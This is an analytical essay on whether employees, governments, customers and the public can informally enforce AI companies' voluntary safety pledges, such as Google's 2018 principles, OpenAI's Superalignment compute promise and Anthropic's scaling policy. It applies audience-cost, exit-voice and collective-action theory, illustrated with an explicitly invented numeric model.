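# Staff, governments and the public as enforcers of AI company pledges

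## Pledges without legal force and the people who might enforce them

AI companies have made many public promises, including to keep AI out of weapons, to test models before release, to set aside computing power for safety research, and to stop training a model if it becomes too dangerous to handle. Few of these promises are legally binding, so when a company breaks one, the consequences, if any, usually come from people who object, such as staff who resign, officials who stop cooperating, or customers who switch to a rival. The question is whether a pledge lasts longer when people who care about it can harm the company for breaking it.

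Three American companies made most of the relevant pledges. Google, owned by Alphabet, is a search, advertising and cloud-computing company. OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founding aim, according to Michigan Public (2026), was to create advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. Anthropic, led by chief executive Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models and is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others appear mainly as co-signatories of promises that governments collected.

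### Pledge, breach and withdrawal

A pledge is a public promise that a company makes about its own conduct and has no legal duty to keep. In June 2018, for example, Google published *AI at Google: our principles*, which listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms. Google described the principles as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not specify how Google or Alphabet would be accountable.

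A promise can be a pledge in this sense even if a government asked for it. In July 2023 seven companies accepted eight commitments at the White House. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) said the companies had "chosen to undertake" them, and the law firm Jones Day's summary, *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), called them non-binding.

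A breach is conduct that contradicts a pledge still in force. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported, from half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to that. One of those sources said nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% each year for four years, or 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost no computing power in the first ten months without yet breaching the pledge. Such loose wording protects a company, because anyone who wants to punish a breach must first show what the company promised.

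Withdrawal is the removal or rewriting of a pledge, announced or not. A company that deletes a promise before doing what it prohibited has breached nothing, although the people who relied on the promise may see little difference. Some pledges even provide for their own revision. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models outpaced its safety measures. It also announced periodic updates, including "course corrections" to existing levels and safety measures. A restructured third version followed in February 2026, and *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes it to lessons from more than two years of use. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) likewise let signatories change their approach if they publicly explain why. A count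 of breaches alone would therefore miss pledges that ended without being broken.

### Legal and informal enforcement

An audience is a group that knows of a pledge, cares whether the company keeps it and could react to a breach. It becomes an informal enforcer if it can hurt the company without going to court or relying on a contract. Many audiences never become enforcers, since even a million people who dislike a decision may have nothing the company wants.

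Elon Musk, who helped start OpenAI and left its board three years later, tried to enforce an alleged pledge in court. In 2024 he sued the company and Altman over what he said was a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. According to Fortune's report on the verdict (2026), he wanted $150 billion in damages redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit conversion undone. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after a three-week trial, the jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had filed too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. OpenAI had argued that it never made such a promise. Even with a very rich plaintiff and a legal basis for the claim (breach of charitable trust), the case did not establish whether OpenAI had broken a promise, because the ruling turned on timing.

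California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that use more than a set amount of computation to train a model. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish required documents, failing to report incidents or making materially false statements about compliance. The attorney general can sue for these penalties, but members of the public cannot.

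Contracts bind only the parties who sign them, and they can conflict with a pledge. HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* describes how the Pentagon pressed AI providers in early 2026 to accept terms that allow "any lawful use" of their systems in classified operations. A company that accepts such terms is bound by them, and its earlier public statement about, say, surveillance gives the military's critics no rights under the contract.

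Voluntary pledges can become legal duties. Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California now requires large developers to publish them. Anthropic, itself a signatory, welcomed the voluntary commitments in its statement on the Paris AI summit that followed Seoul. It also said that governments need to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans, which implies that goodwill and reputation will not be enough.

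### Employees

Staff can put pressure on a company by protesting or resigning. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking Pichai to cancel Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the US military. Dozens resigned the following month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018), and Google published its AI principles in June. In 2026 nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse to supply AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting. Fortune (2026), reporting on that campaign, named one person who had left OpenAI over its Pentagon deal, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics there since November 2024. Signing a letter demands little of an employee and mostly just embarrasses the company, while a resignation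 takes away someone the company may struggle to replace.

The less visible consequence is harder recruiting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this account, which supports his own company's strategy, and he offers no figures. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to seem a good cultural fit at Anthropic have a motive to cite the practice whether or not it mattered to them, which gives rivals a false impression of how much recruits care. If he is right, rivals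 could feel real pressure for a while even where recruits care little, but the pressure would fade once rivals learned to discount what candidates tell them.

### Governments acting without legal powers

Even without a law to apply, a government can invite companies to talks, criticize them, buy or refuse to buy their products, and threaten to legislate. When the White House announced the companies' commitments in 2023, it also said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, and it promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. A company that ignored its promises risked losing access to officials and facing stricter rules later.

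That threat works only if officials are willing to carry it out. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their systems before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had yet to provide access by late April 2024. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department made little threat of doing so, replying that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

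Governments can also use their considerable leverage to press a company to drop its safety limits. HRD reports that the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to relax safety limits on Claude. The label is an official act, so it is a borderline case of informal enforcement.

### Customers and the wider public

Customers can take their money elsewhere, and the public can damage a company's reputation with future customers, recruits and legislators. Companies and governments both acknowledge the importance of these groups. One of the three headings in the 2023 White House document is "Earning the Public's Trust". The accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026 lists the confidence of customers and the public among its aims, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super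 Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

Some customers, though, want what a pledge forbids, and Google lost sales by keeping one such pledge. In *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018), who ran the cloud business, told its clients that Google would not pursue certain types of government contracts and that she hoped they would "understand and respect this decision".

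The public is also a weak enforcer because it sees very little. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House? (2025)* points out that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the White House text gave the public no means of checking what companies had done. Outsiders therefore depend on insiders, such as the people familiar with the team who told Fortune about the missing computing power at OpenAI. Staff who never resign may matter a good deal because they can inform audiences able to do a company more damage than staff can.

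### The pledges at issue

Most of the evidence from the AI industry comes from eight pledges made between 2018 and 2026. The pledges don't specify who would punish a breach, so the last column is a judgement about who was in a position to react at the time.

| Date | What the company or companies promised | Who asked for it | Who could punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google: no AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Employees who protested against Project Maven | Employees, the public |
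| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI: 20% of computing power secured to date for research on controlling highly capable AI | No outside party that the announcement mentions | Safety researchers on the staff, potential recruits |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16: eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | The Biden administration | The White House through threatened regulation, the public |
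| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic: pause training or delay release when safety measures fall behind | Anthropic itself | Employees, recruits, customers |
| 21 May 2024 | 16 organisations, later more: publish a safety framework and hold back models whose severe risks they cannot contain | The UK and South Korean governments | Those governments, the companies' home governments, the public |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI: the same limits as Anthropic on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Employees of OpenAI and Google | Employees, customers, the public |
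| September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI: outside safety assessors with employee-like access | Anthropic itself, which urged others to match it | The assessors by reporting, employees, governments |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies: internal controls, outside audits and board oversight for advanced models | The Trump administration | The administration, customers, the public |

The third column simplifies some cases. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls the 2023 policy unilateral, but the policy thanks ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, for "substantial advice", and cites government proposals in Britain, the EU and the US. OpenAI's statement of February 2026 came one day after staff at OpenAI and Google signed a letter in solidarity with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026).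 The timing is equally consistent with a response to staff pressure and with a chief executive in the middle of a negotiation stating a view he already held. For the assessors, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic first and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised to follow.

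### Why the question is hard to answer

Eight pledges are a small sample, and counting signatories instead of documents is of limited help. All 16 companies that joined the White House commitments accepted essentially the same text, but they differ in their business models and their place in the AI supply chain. If one company kept its word better than another, the reason may be what it sells rather than outside scrutiny.

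Companies also choose what to promise. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended the September 2026 meeting at the White House but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. A company can decline to make a promise it expects to break, or word it loosely. It can also promise what it already does. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said that its safeguards for the models it was then selling overlapped substantially with the White House commitments, which it was already maintaining. Keeping such a promise is weak evidence that any audience influenced the company. The harder part of the policy concerned more dangerous models, for which Anthropic expected "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. Anthropic had to give up almost nothing to keep its promise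 to pause until such models arrived.

Companies also partly choose the people who might enforce their pledges. If Amodei is right that people join Anthropic because of its safety practices, then its pledges helped attract the staff who might later enforce them. When a firm keeps its pledges and has a watchful staff, the reason may be that its founders wanted both, so it would be a mistake to assume that the staff made the firm keep its pledges.

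When a company drops a pledge years after making it, either the larger sums at stake or a change in the pledge's audience could explain the decision, and the dates alone can't show which. By May 2026, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and moving towards one of the largest share listings in history, according to OPB. Anthropic had also confidentially filed a draft for a listing, according to Outlook India. Breaking a pledge can bring in far more money at that size than it could in 2018 or 2023, and a listing adds shareholders who may care about the pledge for quite different reasons, or not at all. The government changed as well. The administration that collected the 2023 commitments was planning legislation to go with them, and three years later its successor was penalising a company for keeping a limit. Separating the effects of money and audience would take a case where only one of them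 changed, which a company's history seldom provides.

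## Theory: when the threat of punishment holds a pledge in place

Since the 1990s, political scientists have studied a problem much like that of company pledges. A head of government publicly threatens another country and must later carry out the threat or back down. No court can make the leader follow through, but voters can punish a leader who doesn't. Scholars call the leader's resulting loss an audience cost. Companies differ from governments in several ways, so the argument needs some changes before it applies to them.

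### Fearon's argument

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled a crisis between two states as a war of attrition, a contest that continues until one side attacks or backs down. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

A leader who has no intention of fighting can claim to be willing to, just as a determined one can, so the other side has little reason to believe either. A public threat is more credible because a leader who makes one will lose support at home by backing down. Leaders who expect to back down therefore have a reason to keep quiet, and those who do make threats are more likely to mean them.

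A leader who would have conceded before making the threat may prefer to fight afterwards, because conceding would now do them more harm. Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that Fearon expected a side "locked in" this way to win once the other side could see that it was. If both sides lock themselves in before learning which is more determined, they can end up at war.

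An audience cost is only the extra loss caused by having made the threat. If a leader gives up a province, the loss of the province itself doesn't count, because it would have been the same without a threat. In Fearon's model, publicly known differences in military strength and interests don't directly affect which side backs down once the crisis has begun. The side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and Fearon expected this to be the democracy when only one side was democratic.

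The model assumes, rather than derives, that audiences punish retreat. According to Snyder and Borghard, theorists have offered two main explanations: the public may conclude that the leader's future commitments are worthless, or that the leader is incompetent. Either explanation could apply to a chief executive.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, later compared audience costs with another way for leaders to be believed. Leaders can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they break a promise, or sink costs, by spending up front, for example on mobilizing troops. OpenAI loosely tied its hands in 2023 when it promised computing power to its safety team. It would have sunk the cost if it had handed over the computing power on the day of the announcement. Leaders in Fearon's model do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk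 of war. Companies have a similar reason to prefer promises, because they give up little until someone insists that they deliver.

### What changes when a company makes the promise

Snyder and Borghard point out that research on audience costs generally deals with threats made during a crisis, not commitments made well in advance. Most AI pledges are advance commitments, and years may pass before keeping one becomes expensive. The audience cost Fearon describes rises as a confrontation continues in public, but the audience cost of dropping a pledge does not rise automatically with time. It is likely to rise only if the company keeps repeating the pledge or uses it to attract staff and customers.

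The punishment also falls on different people. A president who loses an election suffers personally, while a boycott or a wave of resignations hurts the company, and much of the loss falls on its shareholders. A chief executive whose job is safe may accept losses that a politician facing re-election would not. Snyder and Borghard say the threat can be weak for politicians too, because a leader who is about to leave office, or whom nobody can remove, may not care about punishment.

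The theory also fits company pledges better than international crises because a company often makes its pledge to the people who would punish a breach, such as recruits who have heard that it won't build weapons. In a crisis, a foreign government has to believe the threat, while the leader's own public does the punishing. Snyder and Borghard doubt that authoritarian governments understand how a democratic public punishes its leader, and without that understanding they have no reason to find the threat more credible. A company's managers still have to expect the punishment, however, and they may misjudge their own staff.

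### Exit, voice and campaigns

Voters can remove a leader, while the people around a company have a wider choice of weaker punishments. The economist Albert Hirschman sorted these into exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes supplier or an employee resigns. Voice means trying to change the organisation from within by complaining, petitioning or protesting. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

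Exit and voice can strengthen each other. Managers listen more carefully to complaints from people who could leave, so a petition by researchers with offers from rival laboratories carries more weight than the same petition by researchers without them. But exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman observed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they are also the most likely to complain. A group resignation over a broken pledge may therefore hurt the company at first but leave it with staff who are less likely to object later.

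Most customers and citizens have no regular dealings with a company's management, so activists often organise the pressure. In *Private Politics*, Baron (2003) used the title term for conflicts that people settle without relying on law or government. He modelled four parts of such a conflict: an activist and a firm compete to persuade the public, consumers decide whether to boycott, the two sides bargain to end the boycott, and they agree on an arrangement to govern their continuing disagreement. A company pledge can be such an arrangement. No court upholds it, so the company's reason to comply after the boycott ends is the prospect of another, which an activist group can't organise if it has disbanded.

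The approach also helps explain who becomes a target. Baron (2003) lists questions that activists should ask about a firm, including whether it has an image they can exploit. Companies that advertise their caution are therefore more exposed than those that promise nothing, which may discourage promises. Baron (2012) contrasts confrontational activists, who threaten a firm with a harmful campaign unless it changes, with cooperative ones, who offer expertise. ARC Evals, whose advice Anthropic acknowledged in its 2023 policy, looks more like the cooperative kind. A group that depends on a company's goodwill for access may find it awkward to lead a protest when the company breaks a pledge.

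### Why people who care may still do nothing

An audience can want a company to keep its pledge and still fail to act. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a group's effort succeeds, everyone who wanted the result benefits, including those who contributed nothing. Each member is therefore tempted to let others act instead, which is known as the free-rider problem.

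Suppose an engineer would give up $1 million to see her employer keep a pledge. Resigning would cost her $500,000 in unvested shares and raise the chance that the company keeps the pledge by one percentage point, which is worth $10,000 to her, so she stays. Now suppose that 100 engineers are in the same position and that the company would certainly keep the pledge if they all resigned. Each would lose $500,000 but gain something worth $1 million to her, so they would all be better off resigning together than letting the pledge fail. But each would do even better by staying while the other 99 resign, so without some way to act together, none of them resigns.

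Free-riding is less of an obstacle to signing a letter, because each signer gives up so little. The letter may be most useful for showing colleagues how many others feel the same way, which makes later joint action less risky. It also helps the company estimate how much trouble to expect.

Olson argued that small groups find it easier to act together, and that large ones often need rewards for members who take part or penalties for those who don't. At an AI company, a job offer from a rival makes it easier for an employee to resign, while shares that the employee would lose by leaving make it harder. Five specialists whom the company can't replace are in a much better position to enforce a pledge than 5,000 people with common skills, because each specialist's departure makes a visible difference and five people can easily agree on a plan.

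### Attention

People can punish a breach only if they notice it. In *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, Gartzke and Lupu identify a weak point in the theory: it assumes that the public knows what its leaders have said and done. They note that the public generally knows little about politics, especially foreign policy, and that the media may not pass on the information. People outside AI companies probably know even less about how those companies divide computing power among research teams.

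Attention also changes over time. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in which a problem suddenly becomes prominent, stays so briefly and then fades from view, mostly unsolved. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists his five stages: the period before the public takes notice, alarmed discovery and enthusiasm, growing awareness of what progress would cost, gradual loss of interest, and a final stage after the problem has left the public agenda. Some interest remains in the last stage, which Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest" (quoted in Cahn).

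*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* also reports that organizational activity peaks during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. If company pledges follow the same pattern, many were made when public attention was unusually high and about to fall. Fewer people would then be watching by the time a company was tempted to break its pledge.

People can stop paying attention to a cause and still support it. Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern*, a review of a decade of American opinion polls, found that people had largely stopped naming pollution and ecology among the biggest problems but still supported environmental protection. People who have stopped thinking about a pledge may still be angry when someone reminds them of it.

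A breach that lasts for months gives people repeated chances to discover it. If the chance of discovery is 10% each month, independent of earlier months, the chance that someone discovers it within a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. When few people are paying attention, a company can therefore hide a single act more easily than a continuing practice, such as withholding promised resources from a team whose members can see what they receive.

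### A simple model

These ideas fit into one inequality. For each audience, let *n* be the chance that it notices a breach, *a* the chance that it acts once it has noticed, and *c* the cost it imposes if it acts. Let *G* be what the company gains by breaking the pledge. The company keeps the pledge while

*n*₁*a*₁*c*₁ + *n*₂*a*₂*c*₂ + … > *G*,

with one term on the left for every audience. Hirschman's exit and voice affect mainly *c*, Olson's free-rider problem reduces *a*, and Downs's cycle moves *n*.

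Suppose an invented company has one audience, its research staff, and that costs and gains are in millions of dollars. The staff have a 0.9 chance of noticing a breach and a 0.6 chance of acting if they notice, and their action would cost the company 30. The expected punishment is 0.9 × 0.6 × 30 = 16.2. Breaking the pledge would bring in only 10, so the company keeps it. This example is the first row of the table, and each later row changes one of its numbers.

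| Invented case | Chance of noticing | Chance of acting | Cost imposed | Expected punishment | Gain from breaking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.6 | 30 | 16.2 | 10 | Pledge holds |
| Attention fades | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30 | 9 | 10 | Pledge breaks |
| Staff become less willing to act | 0.9 | 0.3 | 30 | 8.1 | 10 | Pledge breaks |
| Staff become easier to replace | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15 | 8.1 | 10 | Pledge breaks |
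| A larger contract comes along | 0.9 | 0.6 | 30 | 16.2 | 50 | Pledge breaks |

Any one of the four changes is enough to break the pledge, so a broken pledge is not enough to identify which change was responsible. Google's removal of its weapons pledge in 2025, for instance, is by itself compatible with all four. Two smaller changes can also break a pledge together when neither would alone. If only the chance of noticing falls, to 0.7, the expected punishment is 12.6. If only the chance of acting falls, to 0.45, it is 12.15. Both figures exceed the gain of 10, so the pledge holds in either case. If both chances fall, the expected punishment is 9.45 and the pledge breaks.

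A second audience can make up for a loss of attention in the first. If customers have a 0.4 chance of noticing a broken pledge and a 0.1 chance of then acting, and a boycott would cost the company 100, they add 4 to the expected punishment. When staff attention falls to 0.5, the expected punishment is then 13 instead of 9, and the company still keeps its pledge.

The model leaves a good deal out. Managers act on what they believe these numbers to be, and their estimates may be too high or too low. Audiences also influence one another, since staff who resign in public tell customers what has happened. Some managers keep promises because they think they should, which the model can represent only as a smaller gain from breaking them. Nobody has measured any of the terms for an AI company, so the inequality can help separate the possible causes but can't predict when a particular pledge will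 break.

### Vague promises

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They argue that this is partly because leaders avoid clear threats. They cite a study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat in twentieth-century crises that committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences". They also left themselves ways out, such as claiming that the threat did not cover what the opponent had done, or that a token gesture had already fulfilled it.

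A leader can also say that circumstances have changed. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there. Snyder and Borghard write that if the public readily accepts such explanations, the theory still holds but applies to far fewer cases.

AI companies can also avoid punishment through vague wording and excuses. Google's 2018 pledge defined weapons by their main purpose, which left room to argue about whether it covered software that analyses drone footage. A company can nearly always cite new technology or new competitors as an excuse. In the model, vague wording makes an audience less likely to recognise a breach, and a good excuse makes it less likely to act.

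One defence of the theory is that cautious wording suggests a company expects some punishment, since a company with nothing to fear from its audience wouldn't need to choose its words carefully. Baum (2004) makes a similar argument in *Going Private* about American presidents, who often avoid public commitments in crises with modest stakes because public scrutiny makes a bad outcome more politically damaging. This explains why weak pledges exist, but it doesn't make them stronger. The threat of punishment offers real protection only where an audience obtained clear wording at the start, when the company wanted something from that audience.

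### Audiences that care about the policy, or want the pledge broken

Snyder and Borghard's more damaging claim is that the public cares far more about what a leader does than about whether it matches what the leader said. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. During the Fashoda crisis of 1898, a confrontation between Britain and France on the Nile, the British government seemed to commit itself to standing firm by publishing its uncompromising diplomatic correspondence. But the British public was already furious with France and would probably have punished a retreat anyway.

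Project Maven raises the same difficulty. Google's employees protested before the company had published its principles, so they were objecting to the military work, not to a broken promise. If employees would oppose such work with or without a pledge, the pledge may add little.

The pledge could still help by telling people when to act. Employees who dislike military contracts in general may disagree about which one is intolerable, and a published limit gives them a common point at which to object. That would make them more likely to notice a breach and to act together. But on this account the pledge gets its force from what the audience wants, so it won't restrain the company if the audience changes its mind.

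Some audiences want the pledge broken from the start. The model can include them by adding the penalty they would impose for keeping the pledge to the gain from breaking it. Suppose the invented company, with its expected punishment of 16.2 and gain of 10, also has a government customer. The customer has a 0.9 chance of noticing that the company still refuses certain work, a 0.8 chance of retaliating if it notices, and the power to inflict a loss of 20. Breaking the pledge now also avoids an expected loss of 14.4, which raises the total gain to 24.4. This exceeds the expected punishment, so the company gives way even though its staff care as much as before. The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic in 2026 was of this type. The theory can accommodate such pressure, but it means that more scrutiny does not always favour the pledge.

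### Punishments that nobody sees

Schultz (2001), in *Looking for Audience Costs*, showed why it is misleading to test the theory by finding leaders who broke their word and checking whether they suffered for it. Leaders who expect severe punishment avoid the situation that would bring it on, so the punishments that researchers observe come disproportionately from weak audiences. Researchers therefore underestimate both how strong audiences are on average and how much democracies differ from other governments. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) notes that some researchers call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason.

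In a hypothetical group of 20 companies, each would gain 10 by breaking a pledge. Ten face an expected punishment of 16.2 and keep their word, while the other ten face 8.1 and break it. A researcher who studies only the breaches will find an average punishment of about 8.1 and conclude that audiences are too weak to matter. But the average expected punishment across all 20 companies is 12.15, and half of them kept their pledges because of the audience.

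The obvious objection is that a theory in which success leaves no trace can excuse any lack of evidence. Snyder and Borghard think Schultz's argument goes too far, because leaders sometimes fail to carry out threats and researchers can observe what happens next. Gartzke and Lupu answer that historical case studies have the same problem as statistics, because no one can trace the causes of an event that didn't happen. A leader who planned to use public opinion this way would also be unlikely to write the plan down. But Gartzke and Lupu concede that the difficulty of testing the theory counts somewhat against it.

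Some political scientists try to estimate the hidden costs. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* treats each country's audience cost as an unknown number in a model of repeated crises that predicts how often countries should start disputes, back down, stand firm or escalate. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* also uses a statistical model to estimate both the costs leaders incurred and those they avoided, and finds that democratic leaders face larger audience costs. Both estimates depend on the model being roughly right and on a long record of disputes between states, so eight AI pledges are too few for this approach.

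Controlled experiments avoid the selection problem because the experimenter decides who breaks a promise. Among real companies, cases in which managers misjudged the audience are especially useful. A company that announces a breach and reverses it within days has probably underestimated its staff or customers. The reversal gives some evidence of their strength, which would have stayed hidden if the company had judged them better and not announced the breach.

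### Promises to do what the company wanted anyway

Fearon's theory gives reason to suspect that companies promise only what they already meant to do. As *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* restates it, leaders who expect to be punished for backing down start crises only if they place a high value on fighting. In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders never bluff. If the theory held perfectly, there would therefore be many sincere promises and very few broken ones.

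Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars now usually treat commitment and signalling as alternative mechanisms. A pledge works as a signal if it shows people what the company intends, and as a commitment if it makes the company behave differently from how it otherwise would. The two are hard to tell apart until the company's intentions change, as they may when keeping the pledge becomes expensive or a new chief executive takes over. After that, only a commitment still restrains the company, because the signal no longer matches the company's intentions. A single refusal to break the pledge at that point, despite the expense, is better evidence of enforcement than years of earlier compliance, although a stubborn founder could also explain it.

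### If attention fades, people leave or a rival goes first

The theory predicts that companies will prefer to withdraw pledges when public attention is low, and that they will do this more often than openly break them. It also predicts that they will first drop pledges that only the general public cares about. Pledges that affect employees' daily work should last longer, because staff know what they are building without press coverage. Regular public reports should help keep pledges in place if people read them. Because public interest returns in bursts, a company that drops a pledge in a quiet year still runs some risk of punishment later.

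Replacing the members of an audience can have the same effect even if attention stays high. Suppose that 600 of a company's 1,000 employees would act against a breach. Over several years, 400 of those 600 leave, and only 100 of their replacements would act. All 1,000 employees may still know about the pledge, but only 300 would now act. If the chance of collective action falls in proportion, it drops from 0.6 to 0.3, which is enough to break the pledge in the table. An election can replace a government audience much faster. So the theory predicts that pledges will fail more often after staff turnover, a change of government or the arrival of new investors, even if the text and publicity stay the same. Newcomers who care more than their predecessors would make the pledge stronger.

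A rival's breach can make a company more or less likely to keep its own pledge. It can raise the gain from breaking the pledge, because the rival now wins contracts that the others refuse, and it gives them the excuse that circumstances have changed. It also weakens the threat of leaving, since employees and customers who want a company that keeps the pledge have fewer places to go. But people who leave the rival may join or buy from a company that still keeps the pledge, which then has more to lose by breaking it. The theory therefore predicts that other companies will soon break the pledge too if the audience is small or scattered, but that some will go on keeping it if enough people are willing to move.

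## Experiments and company records from outside AI

Researchers have tested parts of this theory outside AI. In some experiments, people read about a leader or a company that broke a promise. Other researchers collected the records of hundreds of companies to see what followed a missed target or a protest. The experiments suggest that people usually disapprove of a broken promise when they hear about it, but the company records suggest that hardly anyone does hear about it.

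### Presidents who back down

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) used randomized experiments in American opinion surveys to avoid the selection problem that Schultz described. Respondents read that one country had sent its army to take over another. In one version, the US president stayed out of the conflict. In the other, the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The United States did not intervene in either version, so a lower opinion of the second president had to be a reaction to the empty threat.

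Respondents thought less of the president who had made the threat. Tomz found this penalty across a wide range of conditions, and presidents who had escalated further before retreating lost more support. This is evidence for the assumption in Fearon's model that audiences punish retreat.

But a survey removes most of the obstacles that stop real audiences from acting. Every respondent learns of the retreat because the experimenter describes it, so the chance of noticing in the inequality above is 1. Respondents also give up nothing by expressing disapproval, so nobody is tempted to free-ride. An engineer might say in a survey that she strongly disapproves of her employer's broken pledge and still keep working there.

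The comparison also omits what would have happened if the president had kept his word. Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, points out that Tomz showed that audience costs exist but didn't compare them with the approval a president would lose by going to war. Suppose that backing down lowers a president's approval by 15 points and fighting lowers it by 20. The audience cost is real, but the president still loses less by backing down. The paper used two large survey experiments to measure approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. A company faces the same choice between two losses if keeping a pledge means giving up a contract that its shareholders, and perhaps some of its staff, wanted.

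### What people are objecting to

When approval drops after an empty threat, respondents may be punishing the inconsistency, or some may dislike threats of any kind. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, ran an experiment to separate these two explanations. They call the penalty for threatening force at all a "belligerence cost".

In a hypothetical example, 60% of people approve of a president who stays out of a war without making a threat, 52% approve of one who threatens and then fights, and 40% approve of one who threatens and backs down. Audience cost is usually measured as the gap between the first and last figures, which here is 20 points. But the president who kept his word also lost 8 points, so inconsistency can explain at most 12 of the 20. It may explain fewer, because some people wanted the war and would have been disappointed by peace whatever the president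 had said.

Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency. This is a milder version of Snyder and Borghard's claim that the public cares more about policy than about consistency.

*Decomposing Audience Costs* also reports that audience costs work considerably differently depending on the leader's constituency. Two workforces of the same size could therefore respond quite differently to the same reversal. This fits the prediction that staff turnover can weaken a pledge, but only loosely, because the experiment compared different people at one time and didn't follow a single audience as its members changed.

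Researchers also disagree about why voters punish inconsistent leaders. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) questions whether voters are protecting their country's reputation, and argues that the scenarios in earlier surveys mixed several reasons together. It attributes more of the penalty to the leader seeming incompetent than to inconsistency or belligerence. If people judge companies the same way, a firm that retires a pledge with notice and a long explanation may be punished less than one that does so in obvious disarray, even though the people who relied on the pledge would lose just as much.

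### Excuses that work

In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012), some respondents read that the president had backed down and had explained that new information changed his view of the situation. They punished him much less than respondents who read only that he had backed down.

*Is there a Trump effect?* tested whether audience costs still apply to Donald Trump, given how unusual his presidency was and how sharply it divided the parties. A justification reduced the penalty for both Trump and Barack Obama, so a president doesn't need a reputation for careful deliberation to benefit from an excuse.

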